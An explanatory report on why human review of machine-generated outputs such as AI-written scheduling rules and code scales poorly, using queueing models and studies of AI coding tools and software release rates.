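# Human validation of machine-generated solutions: why it scales poorly and what it costs in real-time applications

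## What is human-in-the-loop validation, and why do systems rely on it?

In human-in-the-loop validation, a machine's output takes effect only after a qualified person has reviewed and approved it. The output might be a draft ruling on a welfare claim, a possible tumour marked on an X-ray or a piece of software. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, describes how this could work in a benefits office. Software would extract data from an applicant's documents, check the data against other records and draft a decision, and an employee would then make the final decision and sign it.

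Having a person approve outputs is an ordinary precaution when there are few of them, but it becomes a problem when a machine can produce them faster than anyone can read them. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, an essay on office work with generative AI, Tate and Yang warn that the human in the loop can become a major bottleneck once AI tools increase the volume of output.

### From generation to deployment

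Most systems of this kind run in four stages. A machine generates candidate outputs, automatic checks filter out the broken ones, an expert reviews the rest, and the approved outputs go into use (deployment).

A parcel company with 200 vans might use software to choose each van's next job when the van becomes free. The software follows a scheduling rule, a short program that scores each waiting job and sends the van to the one with the highest score. Such a rule is a heuristic, a method that finds a good answer quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one. Companies use heuristics because an exact search can take exponentially longer as the number of vans and parcels grows. Writing a good heuristic has been specialist work. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, note that someone has to express the business problem as variables,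 constraints and an objective, and then code a method that solves it.

Our company has a language model write the code. The prompt describes the problem and specifies the form of the answer. In *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026), for instance, the model must supply a one-sentence description and a Python function called "score", which takes the features of a job and the state of the workshop and returns a single number. The company can ask for hundreds of such functions, or feed test results back so that the model can revise them, as *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (2026) does for factory production and automated vehicles.

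Tests then check whether the code runs and returns a number. A simulator replays last month's orders to check whether the rule overloads a van, misses a promised delivery window or keeps a driver on the road past the legal limit. The company needs these tests because models and algorithms from a language model may omit constraints or contradict themselves (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models for Operations Research*).

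An operations expert reads the surviving versions, looks at the schedules they produce in simulation, and approves, alters or rejects each one. On Monday the approved rule starts dispatching vans. Because the expert approved a rule, one approval covers thousands of dispatches. If the company instead asked the model for new routes every morning, the expert would have to approve them every morning. Having the machine write the method instead of the answers is called automated algorithm design.

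Real projects already work much like this. *Accelerated Genetic Programming Hyper-Heuristics for Simulation-Based Scheduling via Agentic AI* (2026) describes a team that used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to speed up its scheduling code. The agent finds the slow parts and changes them, and a test using checksums (numbers that represent the correct solution) shows whether a change has broken anything. A programmer inspects the output, independently measures the running time again, and makes the final decision on what enters the code base.

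### What happens if nobody acts

Forms of oversight can be told apart by what happens when the overseer is away. Under human-in-the-loop validation, a new dispatch rule waits for approval, and the vans keep running on the old one. Under human-on-the-loop supervision, the output takes effect at once while a person watches and can intervene. If that person is away, the new rule keeps dispatching vans, whether it is good or bad. A bank that blocks suspicious payments automatically, with an analyst who can reverse the block, works this way. After-the-fact review means checking some or all outputs once they are already in use. If the reviewer is away, a fault lasts longer, and later review cannot undo the late deliveries it has already caused.

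| Arrangement | When the person acts | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop validation | Before the output takes effect | The output never takes effect |
| Human-on-the-loop supervision | While the system is running | The output takes effect and stands |
| After-the-fact review | Once the output is in use | Faults continue until someone looks |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. The process cannot produce an effective decision without the contribution of a person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can prevent or change a decision that would otherwise go ahead. They place the dividing line between levels 5 and 6 of a scale of automation from 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it gives the human a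 limited time to veto before it proceeds. The scale treats this as one more step, but Baum and Laux consider it a change in kind because silence now counts as consent.

Under their definition, a mandatory click on "approve" is a gate even if the person clicks without reading. Being in the loop describes a person's position in the process and doesn't guarantee a good check.

A weekly batch review can still stop a bad decision if it happens before release, but a weekly audit of decisions already in force can only improve future ones. Online platforms mostly review decisions after they take effect. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, explains that software may make the initial decision on a post and that, under EU law, "appropriately qualified staff" become involved only afterwards.

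One machine can combine several arrangements. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change and chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, the same car brakes too quickly for anyone to intervene, though a person may have set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

The term is used inconsistently. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who can only take or ignore the one route a program suggests. They call this "trivial monitoring" and class it with human-on-the-loop systems, although a route that needs the driver's consent has a gate under Baum and Laux's test. Chiodo and colleagues focus on how far the person shapes the answer. A driver could also choose among several routes, or answer a series of questions about the trip while the program is still working. They argue that this kind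 of repeated involvement offers more chances to catch a problem early. It also takes more of the person's time. Validation as defined here sits near the end of their range with the least human involvement, because the expert comes in after the machine has finished and mostly says yes or no.

### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

Engineers separate two questions that a reviewer tends to face at once. NASA's systems engineering guidance phrases them as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Engineers answer the first through verification, which compares the product with its approved requirements. They answer the second through validation, which starts from a description of how people will use the product and tests whether it serves them under realistic conditions.

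For the parcel company, the specification might require that no van carry more than 900 kilograms, that every parcel arrive within its window, and that total mileage be as low as possible. A program can verify all of that. Suppose the rule with the lowest mileage sends the same three drivers to the district with no parking every day, and leaves a pharmacy's insulin for the last ten minutes of its window, when one traffic jam would make it late. The rule meets the specification, but no sensible operations manager would want it.

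Da Ros and colleagues make a similar distinction within optimisation projects. People have to confirm both that the formal model resembles the real situation and that the code does what the model prescribes. If the model is wrong, even flawless code will apply the wrong rule, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the error because they come from the same specification.

In everyday use, "human validation" covers both verification and validation. Test suites rarely capture a whole specification, so the expert verifies whatever the tests left out and also judges whether the rule suits the business. The distinction still matters for deciding what to automate. A program can do the verification once someone states the requirement exactly, but validation depends on knowing what people need, and some of that has never been written down.

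### Why ask a person at all

Systems probably rely on human validation most of all because some requirements are unwritten. *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* warns that benchmark objectives may leave out fairness, service quality and constraints on workers, so deployment calls for code review and representative operational testing. An operations expert knows dozens of such requirements and could not list them on request, but recognises a violation on sight. A company can improve its tests by writing down each requirement once it surfaces, but new ones keep appearing, for example when a customer is added or a bridge closes.

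A related reason is that tests cover only some of the conditions a system will meet. A simulator that replays October's orders provides no evidence about the week before Christmas. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives the example of a self-driving car that relies on road markings, which may be worn away or missing. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that a system may not detect that it has left the conditions its designers assumed, so they cannot rely on it to hand over control. A person reviewing the system's output might notice the change.

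The EDPS is sceptical of treating people as a safety net, because flawed algorithms often produce subtle errors that trained users also overlook. It adds in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a system which needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until it has been fixed. On this view, human review is for the errors that remain after good design and testing, and a company that uses its experts to catch routine bugs is misusing them.

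Systems also rely on human validation for accountability. Tate and Yang observe that the law treats AI tools as property, which cannot hold duties, so people or organisations must bear responsibility. A signature identifies someone who can explain why the rule went live, but it can also identify someone to blame. Chiodo and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the person who absorbs responsibility when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash, while the faulty system stays in place.

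And sometimes the law requires a person, as EU rules do for certain automated decisions and high-risk AI systems.

These reasons justify different amounts of checking. The value of review meant to find unwritten requirements and errors that tests miss depends on what it finds, so a better test or a better reviewer could change how much review is worthwhile. A signature required for accountability or legal compliance may remain necessary even if the signer never catches a fault. Organisations often give all these reasons together, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular check is working.

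### Who can do the checking

A reviewer needs knowledge of the field, knowledge of the particular system, and the authority to reject its solution. At the parcel company, the dispatcher has twenty years' experience but has never read code, the software engineer has no delivery experience, and the director can approve anything but knows neither job, so none of them can review the scheduling rule alone.

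Knowledge of the system takes time to build and becomes outdated. The EDPS recommends training on a system's capabilities, limits and known failures, and warns that an update to the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. For example, an expert who understood an earlier version of a simulator may not know what the current one leaves out.

Operators need authority they can use in practice. The EDPS says job descriptions should state that operators may override the system, and that operators should be able to halt it entirely without fear of reprisal. It cites a 2020 British case in which the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

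Few people combine all of this, and those who do usually have another job, often the one the machine is meant to help with. Good practice worsens the shortage. The EDPS advises a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight, and independent checks by more than one person for decisions with serious effects on individuals. Hiring does not solve the shortage quickly, because expertise comes from years of doing the work. Tate and Yang ask where the next generation of reviewers will come from if organisations stop recruiting juniors because AI now does the junior tasks.

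### What the check costs

The most obvious burden of human validation is reviewer time. Review capacity is the number of hours qualified reviewers have available per day or week. If the language model writes 200 scheduling rules overnight and the tests discard 180, an expert still has to read the remaining 20. At 45 minutes each, that takes 15 hours, or about two working days away from running the fleet. The model can write another 200 rules the next night, before the expert has finished the first batch.

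Human validation also adds delay, both while an output waits in the queue and while a reviewer checks it. How much this matters depends on the latency budget, the longest time a system can wait for an answer before the answer loses its value or waiting does harm. If a better scheduling rule arrives two days late, the company uses the old rule for two more days. But when a van breaks down with forty parcels on board, a new plan is useful for only a few minutes. A system that waits for approval in such a case needs a fallback action to take if no human answers within the latency budget, and that action may be worse than the plan awaiting review.

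The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer catches. A fault that gets through and shows up in use is an escaped error, and the human effort needed to repair the damage is rework. A reviewer can also refuse a correct output or change it for the worse, which is called a false rejection. This error is harder to notice because the company never sees the deliveries that the better rule would have made.

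Reducing one of these drawbacks tends to worsen another. If the expert spends ten minutes on each rule instead of 45, the 20 rules take a little over three hours and the queue is cleared by lunchtime. But the insulin problem takes half an hour of reading schedules to spot, so the expert misses it before the vans leave.

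## Why do review queues grow faster than the output they check?

At ten minutes each, the parcel company's expert could clear 20 scheduling rules by lunchtime if all 20 were waiting at the start of the day and nothing else came in. Most review work instead arrives unpredictably through the day, so the wait depends on how items bunch together. In the formulas of queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the average wait rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the reviewer's workload grows.

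### One reviewer, random arrivals

Suppose the company's software also proposes changes to its standing routes, and one expert has to approve each change. The proposals arrive at random times but at a steady average rate, and the time since the last one doesn't help predict when the next will come. Checking times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so most checks take less than 10 minutes and about one in twenty takes more than half an hour.

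The expert can handle six proposals an hour. Utilisation (ρ) is the share of this capacity that incoming work takes up, so three proposals an hour put the expert at 50%. The average wait before a check begins is

wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × average checking time

| Proposals per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50% | 10 minutes | 0.5 |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40 minutes | 3.2 |
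| 5.4 | 90% | 90 minutes | 8.1 |
| 5.7 | 95% | 190 minutes | 18 |
| 6.0 | 100% | no limit | no limit |

The number waiting, in the last column, equals the arrival rate times the average wait (Little's law). Going from 4.8 to 5.7 proposals an hour adds 19% to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long.

Review queues grow faster than output because the expert can work off a backlog only in the time that new work leaves free. At 50% utilisation that is 30 minutes in every hour, so a backlog of one hour's work takes about two hours to clear. At 95% it is three minutes in every hour, and the same backlog takes about 20 hours, during which another burst of proposals may arrive. Quiet spells don't make up for busy ones, since an idle expert can't check proposals that haven't arrived yet. At 100% the expert has just enough time on average, but none to make up for idle minutes, so the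 backlog doesn't settle around any level. Above 100%, the backlog grows even if proposals arrive at regular intervals. If seven arrive every hour and the expert can check about six, about one an hour is left over.

A manager who fills an expert's day with reviews is therefore choosing a long queue, even if the expert never falls behind on average.

### Ten reviewers, one queue or ten

Now give the company ten reviewers and ten times as many proposals, 48 an hour, so that utilisation is again 80%. If anyone can check anything, each proposal goes to the first person who is free. It has to wait only when all ten are busy, and the Erlang C formula gives the probability of that. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, uses it to model doctors who work with an AI's diagnoses. For N reviewers, with a = Nρ, the probability of waiting is

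P = B ÷ (A + B)

where B = (a^N ÷ N!) ÷ (1 − ρ), and A is the sum of a^k ÷ k! for k from 0 to N − 1. Here a is 8, B comes to about 1,479 and A to about 2,136, so 41% of proposals have to wait. The average wait over all proposals is P × checking time ÷ (N(1 − ρ)), or 0.41 × 10 ÷ 2, which is about 2 minutes.

If each reviewer can check only one subject, the company has ten separate one-person queues, and a proposal waits 40 minutes on average. That is 20 times as long as in a shared queue with the same staff and workload, because a proposal about refrigerated goods has to wait for the refrigeration expert even when the other nine reviewers are idle. At 95% utilisation, the average wait is about 17 minutes in the shared queue and 190 minutes with specialists.

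Tsitsiklis and Xu (2015), in *Flexible Queueing Architectures*, compare shared and specialist queues as the number of servers and subjects grows at constant utilisation. The wait in the shared queue falls towards zero, while the specialists' wait doesn't change. Specialists are also more exposed to shifts in demand. If one subject attracts more work than its only expert can handle, that queue grows without limit, whereas a shared queue remains stable as long as total demand stays below total capacity. This matters for machine-generated work because a language model can switch from scheduling rules to warehouse layouts faster than the people who check its output can.

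Partial cross-training recovers much of the difference. Tsitsiklis and Xu prove that the wait still vanishes in very large systems if the number of servers per subject grows faster than the logarithm of the system's size and the overlaps between subjects follow a suitable pattern. Dividing the servers into self-contained teams is simpler but gives weaker guarantees. *Queuing with future information* (2012) describes another compromise, in which a central pool holds a small share of the capacity and separate stations keep the rest. As utilisation goes from 99% to 99.9%, the delay grows about tenfold without the pool but only by about half with it. These results hold in the limit of large systems, so they don't show how many people a team of ten should train. They also assume that a cross-trained reviewer works as fast and as well as a specialist, which is doubtful for difficult checks.

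### When AI writes the first draft

In the formulas so far, an item is finished once it is checked. In practice, reviewers miss some faults, which come back as rework, often for the same people. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model this in *Queue & AI*.

The model treats a team as a single server that supplies C hours of human attention per hour. Tasks arrive at random at a rate λ, and staff do some of them entirely by hand. For the rest, an AI supplies a draft using almost no human time, and a reviewer spends r hours checking it. Most of these tasks need no further attention, but if the reviewer misses a fault, rework takes another R hours, for a total of r + R.

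Longer checks let fewer faults through. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the probability of an escaped error follows the curve

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the probability that an unread draft is faulty, p∞ is the probability that it has a fault no amount of reading would reveal, and κ is the reviewer's skill at finding the other faults. Suppose that 14% of drafts are faulty, that reading can never reveal the fault in 2% of all drafts, and that every six minutes of reading halves the number of undetected faults among the other 12%. The reviewer then finds fewer faults with each extra minute, and 8% of drafts still have an undetected fault after six minutes, 5% after twelve and 3.5% after eighteen.

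For the wait, Bartolucci and Vivo use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s and works for any distribution of task times:

wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × m ÷ C

In this formula, m is the average attention a task needs, and c² measures how uneven task times are. It is the squared coefficient of variation, or the variance of task times divided by the square of their mean. For exponential times, c² is 1, so the middle factor is also 1 and the formula matches the one for a single reviewer. If every route change took exactly 10 minutes to check, c² would be 0 and the waits in the table above would halve. If c² were 9, the waits would be five times as long as those in the table.

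### A shorter task and a longer wait

Suppose a team has a capacity of 1, and a task done by hand takes 1 hour on average with a c² of 0.25. With AI, a reviewer spends 0.2 hours (12 minutes) on each draft but misses a fault in 5% of drafts, and each of those needs 10 hours of rework. The average falls to 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.7 hours per task, which a manager would report as a 30% saving.

| | By hand | With AI |
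|---|---|---|
| Average attention per task | 1 hour | 0.7 hours |
| Squared coefficient of variation | 0.25 | 9.7 |
| Average wait at 0.5 tasks an hour | 0.6 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Average wait at 0.95 tasks an hour | 11.9 hours | 7.4 hours |

At 0.5 tasks an hour, AI makes the wait more than three times as long, even though the team is busy 35% of the time instead of 50%. A new task that arrives when the team is busy has to wait for the current job to finish. With AI, that job is usually a repair, because the one task in twenty that needs a repair takes up 73% of the team's working time. The current job has on average 3.7 hours left, compared with about 38 minutes when staff do everything by hand.

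At 0.95 tasks an hour, spare capacity matters more. Staff working by hand have only 5% of their time free to clear a backlog, so even small jobs pile up. With AI, they have about a third of their time free and can clear the backlog from a ten-hour repair before the next few repairs arrive. The two arrangements give the same wait at about 0.91 tasks an hour.

Bartolucci and Vivo derive the general condition. With H for work by hand, A for AI and τ for the average attention per task, AI shortens the wait only if

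(1 + c²_A) ÷ (1 + c²_H) < (τ_H ÷ τ_A)² × (1 − λτ_A ÷ C) ÷ (1 − λτ_H ÷ C)

The left side is how much more uneven AI has made the work. The right side is how much more uneven the work can get before waits get longer, which grows with the time saved and with how busy the team was before AI arrived. In the example, the left side is 8.6, and the right side is 2.7 at 0.5 tasks an hour and 13.7 at 0.95. Bartolucci and Vivo call it a "variance wedge" when the average task gets shorter but the wait gets longer.

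The effect can occur without a repair as long as the one in the example. In Bartolucci and Vivo's own illustration, AI cuts the average time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 and raises c² from 0.10 to 1.25. The wait is still longer with AI when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour.

In this model, the best share of tasks to send to the AI is either none or all, because if moving one task from manual work to AI lengthens the wait, so does moving the next. This assumes the tasks are alike. A real team would send the AI its routine tasks and keep the awkward ones, so a mixture could be best.

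A short trial can easily miss the wedge. A team that receives 0.5 tasks an hour handles about 80 in a 160-hour month. Only about four of those would need repair, and some repairs might not surface until after the trial. Bartolucci and Vivo consider the unevenness of AI-assisted work the hardest quantity in the model to estimate, because rare events determine it.

### Why a busy reviewer checks less

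In the examples above every draft gets the same check. Bartolucci and Vivo also let the reviewer glance at a draft, estimate the probability π that it contains a fault, and decide how long to read. An hour of reading costs θ, because it delays everything else in the queue, and an escaped error costs K. The reviewer picks the reading time that minimises

θr + Kπ × e^(−κr)

The solution is a risk threshold of θ ÷ (κK). The reviewer passes any draft below the threshold unread, and reads any draft above it until the remaining risk falls to it.

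Suppose, as before, that an escaped error costs €1,000 and six minutes of reading halve the risk. On a quiet day, an hour of the reviewer's time costs the queue €50, so the threshold is 0.7% and a draft with a 10% chance of a fault gets 23 minutes. On a busy day, the hour costs €300, so the threshold rises to 4.3% and the same draft gets 7 minutes. This calculation assumes the reviewer is neither tired nor careless. Fatigue, which a later section covers, would add to the effect.

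The cost θ depends on the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo set it equal to the extra waiting cost that a little more attention per task would cause, and look for a value at which the reviewers' choices and the resulting congestion are consistent. In one illustration, they keep the arrival rate fixed and make risky drafts more common. Those drafts need more reading and cause more rework, so the team gets busier and the threshold triples from about 11% to 33%, which means reviewers skip more drafts when more drafts are faulty. Bartolucci and Vivo add that the threshold plausibly rises with load but need not, since the reviewers' choices also change the load.

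Other models reach similar conclusions. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, consider software that decides low-risk cases itself and sends the rest to a queue for human experts. They prove that the best risk cut-off for human review never falls as the queue lengthens, and generally rises, because each extra case delays all those behind it. When the software becomes less reliable, the cut-off should fall only if the added risk outweighs the added congestion. In Xiao's model, a doctor who quickly confirms the AI's diagnosis takes 5 minutes and is right 90% of the time, while an independent diagnosis takes 10 minutes and is right 95% of the time. Higher congestion or staffing costs favour the quick confirmation, and more serious errors favour the independent diagnosis. This trade-off predates generative AI. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under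 Congestion*, analysed when a diagnostician should run one more test while other people wait.

These models describe what a reviewer should do, and people may act differently. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested such rules in a laboratory, including the rule that it is sometimes right to diagnose with little or no information, and found that people systematically departed from them. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) provide some evidence from real work in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, which studied promotions that left US patent examiners with less time per application. After being promoted, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. The time pressure came from a promotion, not a queue, so the study supports the link between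 time and scrutiny but doesn't test the rest of the argument.

### When AI relieves an overloaded team

If a team has more work than it can do by hand, its queue grows without limit, and unevenness is a secondary concern. The team needs to get its average load below capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can do this only if

r + p(r) × μ_R < τ_H

where μ_R is the average rework after an escaped error. Review plus expected rework must take less human attention than doing the task by hand. The time the AI needs to write the draft doesn't appear in the condition at all, so a faster model gives no relief unless its drafts are also easier to check or less often wrong.

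The team must also send at least a share (λτ_H − C) ÷ (λ(τ_H − τ_A)) of its tasks to the AI. If the team in the example received 1.2 tasks an hour, this minimum would be 56%. If it sent all of them to the AI, utilisation would be 84% and the queue would no longer grow without limit, but the average wait would still be about 20 hours because of the repairs.

Suppose this team tries to catch up by halving its checks from 12 minutes to 6. On the error curve above, the share of escaped errors rises from 5% to 8%, and the average attention per task rises from 0.7 hours to 0.9. Utilisation reaches 108%, so the team can no longer keep up.

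This complicates the claim that busy reviewers should check less. Bartolucci and Vivo hold K, the penalty for an escaped error, constant as the queue grows. That is reasonable if customers or another department deal with the error. If the same reviewers do the repairs, an escaped error does more harm when they are busy, because ten hours of repair then delay more work. When K includes this delay, the threshold still rises with congestion, but it can't go above 1 ÷ (κμ_R). In the example the limit is 1.4%, while an average draft has a 12% chance of a fault that reading could reveal. The team's total work is lowest with a reading time of about 18 minutes, longer than the 12 it started with. Passing drafts unread to shorten the queue is therefore right only if somebody else has to repair them.

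Organisations often can't see the time spent on repairs, because another team or a customer does them. The reviewers then record 12 minutes per draft and no rework, so the AI appears to have saved 80% of the work.

### What the model leaves out

*Queue & AI* contains no data from a real workplace. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the error curve's shape for its simplicity and diminishing returns, and nobody has fitted it to reviewers' actual performance. If careful reading tends to find the worst faults first, the remaining repairs would be shorter and the variance wedge smaller. The paper's model also treats the AI's quality as constant, though a better AI model or better instructions could lower the error rate within months.

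Modeling a team as a single server is crude. Junior staff may lose work to the AI while the few senior people who can approve its drafts get more, and an average over the whole team would hide that. Specialists would lengthen the waits further, as they do for the parcel company. Random arrivals are also a mild assumption, because work that comes in bursts, such as before a deadline or after a product release, raises the wait in roughly the same way as uneven task times. Bursts don't change the point at which the team becomes overloaded.

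The worked example probably depends most on the assumption that nobody interrupts a repair. If reviewers could put a ten-hour repair aside whenever a new draft came in, new drafts would wait only briefly, but repairs would take longer to finish. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage the faulty output does before the repair is finished.

The condition for relieving an overloaded team is more reliable than the waits of 2.0 and 7.4 hours, which depend on all of the assumptions. The condition follows from comparing average work with capacity, and it holds for any queue order and any shape of error curve.

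Wang and Rachev obtain a similar limit for systems that send only risky cases to a person. Suppose a bank's software handles 600 payments an hour, and its safety standard requires an analyst to check the riskiest 2%, or 12 an hour. When criminals change their methods, the software becomes less reliable, and the same standard requires checking 5%, or 30 an hour. Three analysts can together check 18 an hour. If the bad periods take up a fifth of the time, the average demand is 15.6 an hour, and the analysts can clear the backlog between them. If they take up two fifths, the average is 19.2, and no rule for choosing cases can both meet the standard and keep the queue from growing, so the bank has to hire analysts or turn payments away.

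### Volume times load

A simpler account leaves out waiting altogether. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, multiplies the number of outputs submitted for review (V) by the reviewer time each one needs (L), and requires the product to stay within review capacity (C):

V × L ≤ C

When the review work exceeds capacity, reviewers skip some outputs or read each less thoroughly, so the detection rate falls. Suppose a team receives 1,000 outputs a month, 5% of them faulty, and catches 80% of the faults. It finds 40 and misses 10. If the volume doubles and the detection rate drops to 60%, the team finds 60 faults and misses 40. Its records show more faults caught, even though four times as many get through.

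Naito focuses mainly on growth over years. If V × L grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity, however much slack there was at the start. At 30% annual load growth, doubling capacity by adding reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, and a one-time, permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time that remains.

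More accurate AI doesn't necessarily reduce reviewers' workload. Naito divides a reviewer's work into deciding what kind of statement an output makes, judging whether it is right, and acting on the result. Better models mainly make the judging easier, and they may encourage people to submit more. If applications to a regulator triple while the share that end in harmful approvals halves, harmful approvals still rise by half.

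Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis and had no direct evidence on whether the time per output is growing. The inequality also leaves out delays that occur below capacity. A team at 95% utilisation counts as within capacity, though its work may be waiting for hours. Bartolucci and Vivo model utilisation below capacity but hold the arrival rate constant, so their model doesn't show how quickly a team might reach the limit.

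Suppose a single expert checks route changes, starting at 50% utilisation, and the number of proposals grows by 30% a year. The average wait is 10 minutes at the start, 19 minutes after one year and 55 minutes after two. It reaches 40 minutes after about 21 months, and ten months later the expert reaches 100% utilisation and the wait grows without limit. These figures assume a steady load at each point, so with a rising load the actual queue would lag somewhat behind them. The company has little reason to think anything is wrong for most of this period, and when the wait becomes noticeable, it has less than a year to train another reviewer.

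Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit work, errors do serious harm, no mechanical test can determine whether an output is right, and a person or organisation is accountable for the result. The main examples are patent examination, litigation and academic peer review. A patent office, for instance, has to accept whatever the public files. The argument does not cover a hospital with a fixed staff, because its number of cases depends on the patients it treats, or the parcel company, which can ask its language model for 20 rules a night instead of 200.

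## What happened when machines produced more than experts could check?

Many software companies have pushed their machines to produce more, although they could also ask for less. Software is now probably the best-documented case of review failing to keep pace, because code-sharing systems record when each step happens. A programmer saves a small set of edits as a commit. One or more commits make up a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reads and approves before anyone merges it into the main code. This approval is human-in-the-loop validation. From time to time the project publishes a release, the version that people install.

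### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant code-sharing site, and combined the public record of their work with Microsoft's data on which AI tools each developer used. Autocomplete, the oldest kind of tool, suggests code as a programmer types. Interactive agents edit files and run tests while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents work alone and submit a finished pull request.

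Programmers often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute to the tool work they would have done anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool but had been similarly active one year earlier. They went back a year because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They compared how much each person's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption had changed from its earlier average.

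| Weekly output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

Developers who used interactive agents changed more than eight times as many lines of code as before but published only a fifth more releases. The increase in releases varied by tool. Releases rose by about 29% among users of Anthropic's Claude Code and hardly at all among users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents, though the estimates for individual tools are imprecise.

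Lines of code rose more than releases partly because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. But longer code can't explain why pull requests rose by 65% and releases by only 20%. A busy period around adoption can't explain much of the increase in output either. When Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software for deployment, its adopters' commits settled 23% higher, compared with 109% for adopters of interactive agents.

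The study gives weaker evidence on why the gains shrink. Between a pull request and a release, people have to review the change, decide what the product needs, test the whole product and judge whether it is ready. The data don't separate review from these other steps, and many of the developers work on small public projects. There are also obstacles after review. The number of new iPhone apps roughly doubled, to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, while the total number of ratings for each month's new apps stayed about level from 2024 to 2025.

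O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, a company whose service builds and tests code automatically. Activity was extremely high on the branches where programmers draft new features, but the flow of changes into the main code was flat or falling. The article also quotes Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, who said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, code review and security now do.

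### A limit on what more code can add

To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain of stages. Each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing it and fitting it together:

result = (w × x^q + (1 − w) × h^q)^(1/q), where q = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here x is the incoming work and h is the human effort, both relative to their levels before AI, and w is the weight of the incoming work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is zero, a stage needs both in fixed proportions, just as a second delivery van adds nothing without a second driver. The larger σ is, the more extra code can raise a stage's output without extra human effort.

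The estimate is σ = 0.25, which makes q equal to −3. Suppose there is just one stage, both inputs have equal weight and both start at 1. Then

result = (½ × x^(−3) + ½ × h^(−3))^(−1/3)

If the machine doubles its output and human effort stays the same, the result rises by 21%. As x grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the result approaches the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, so even unlimited machine output adds only about 26%. At that limit, doubling the result requires doubling the human effort.

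The weight that best fits the data is 0.75, which raises the ceiling for a single stage to 59%. But code must pass through five more stages before it becomes a release, and each one reduces the gain. With these values, the model predicts that unlimited code would raise releases by about 9%, hardly more than it predicts for the threefold increase that autocomplete brought.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a loose fit. They chose two numbers to match five measurements for autocomplete and assumed that every stage works alike. Interactive agents then exceeded the supposed ceiling, with 20% more releases instead of 9%, probably because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising a change for its reviewer. So the ceiling applies to tools that only write code, and it rises as tools help with more stages. The measured effect of Claude Code also rose sharply when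 a stronger model arrived in November 2025, so the figures are probably too low for current tools.

The calculation also assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed, but in a company, people who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

### Where the extra code waited

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied companies where machines produced more than experts could check. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data link changes on GitHub to teams' task tickets, so Chen and Stratton could follow a piece of work from the first edit until it was in use.

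Companies adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security and legal approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared how companies changed after adoption with how others changed over the same months. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tools. That is plausible if approval times determined which companies adopted first, but less so if the fastest-growing companies hurried to adopt.

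In the August 2026 version of their paper, which covers 718 firms, Chen and Stratton found that adopting coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of tickets that teams finished didn't rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Bigger tickets could have hidden an improvement, but they found no sign that tickets had become bigger.

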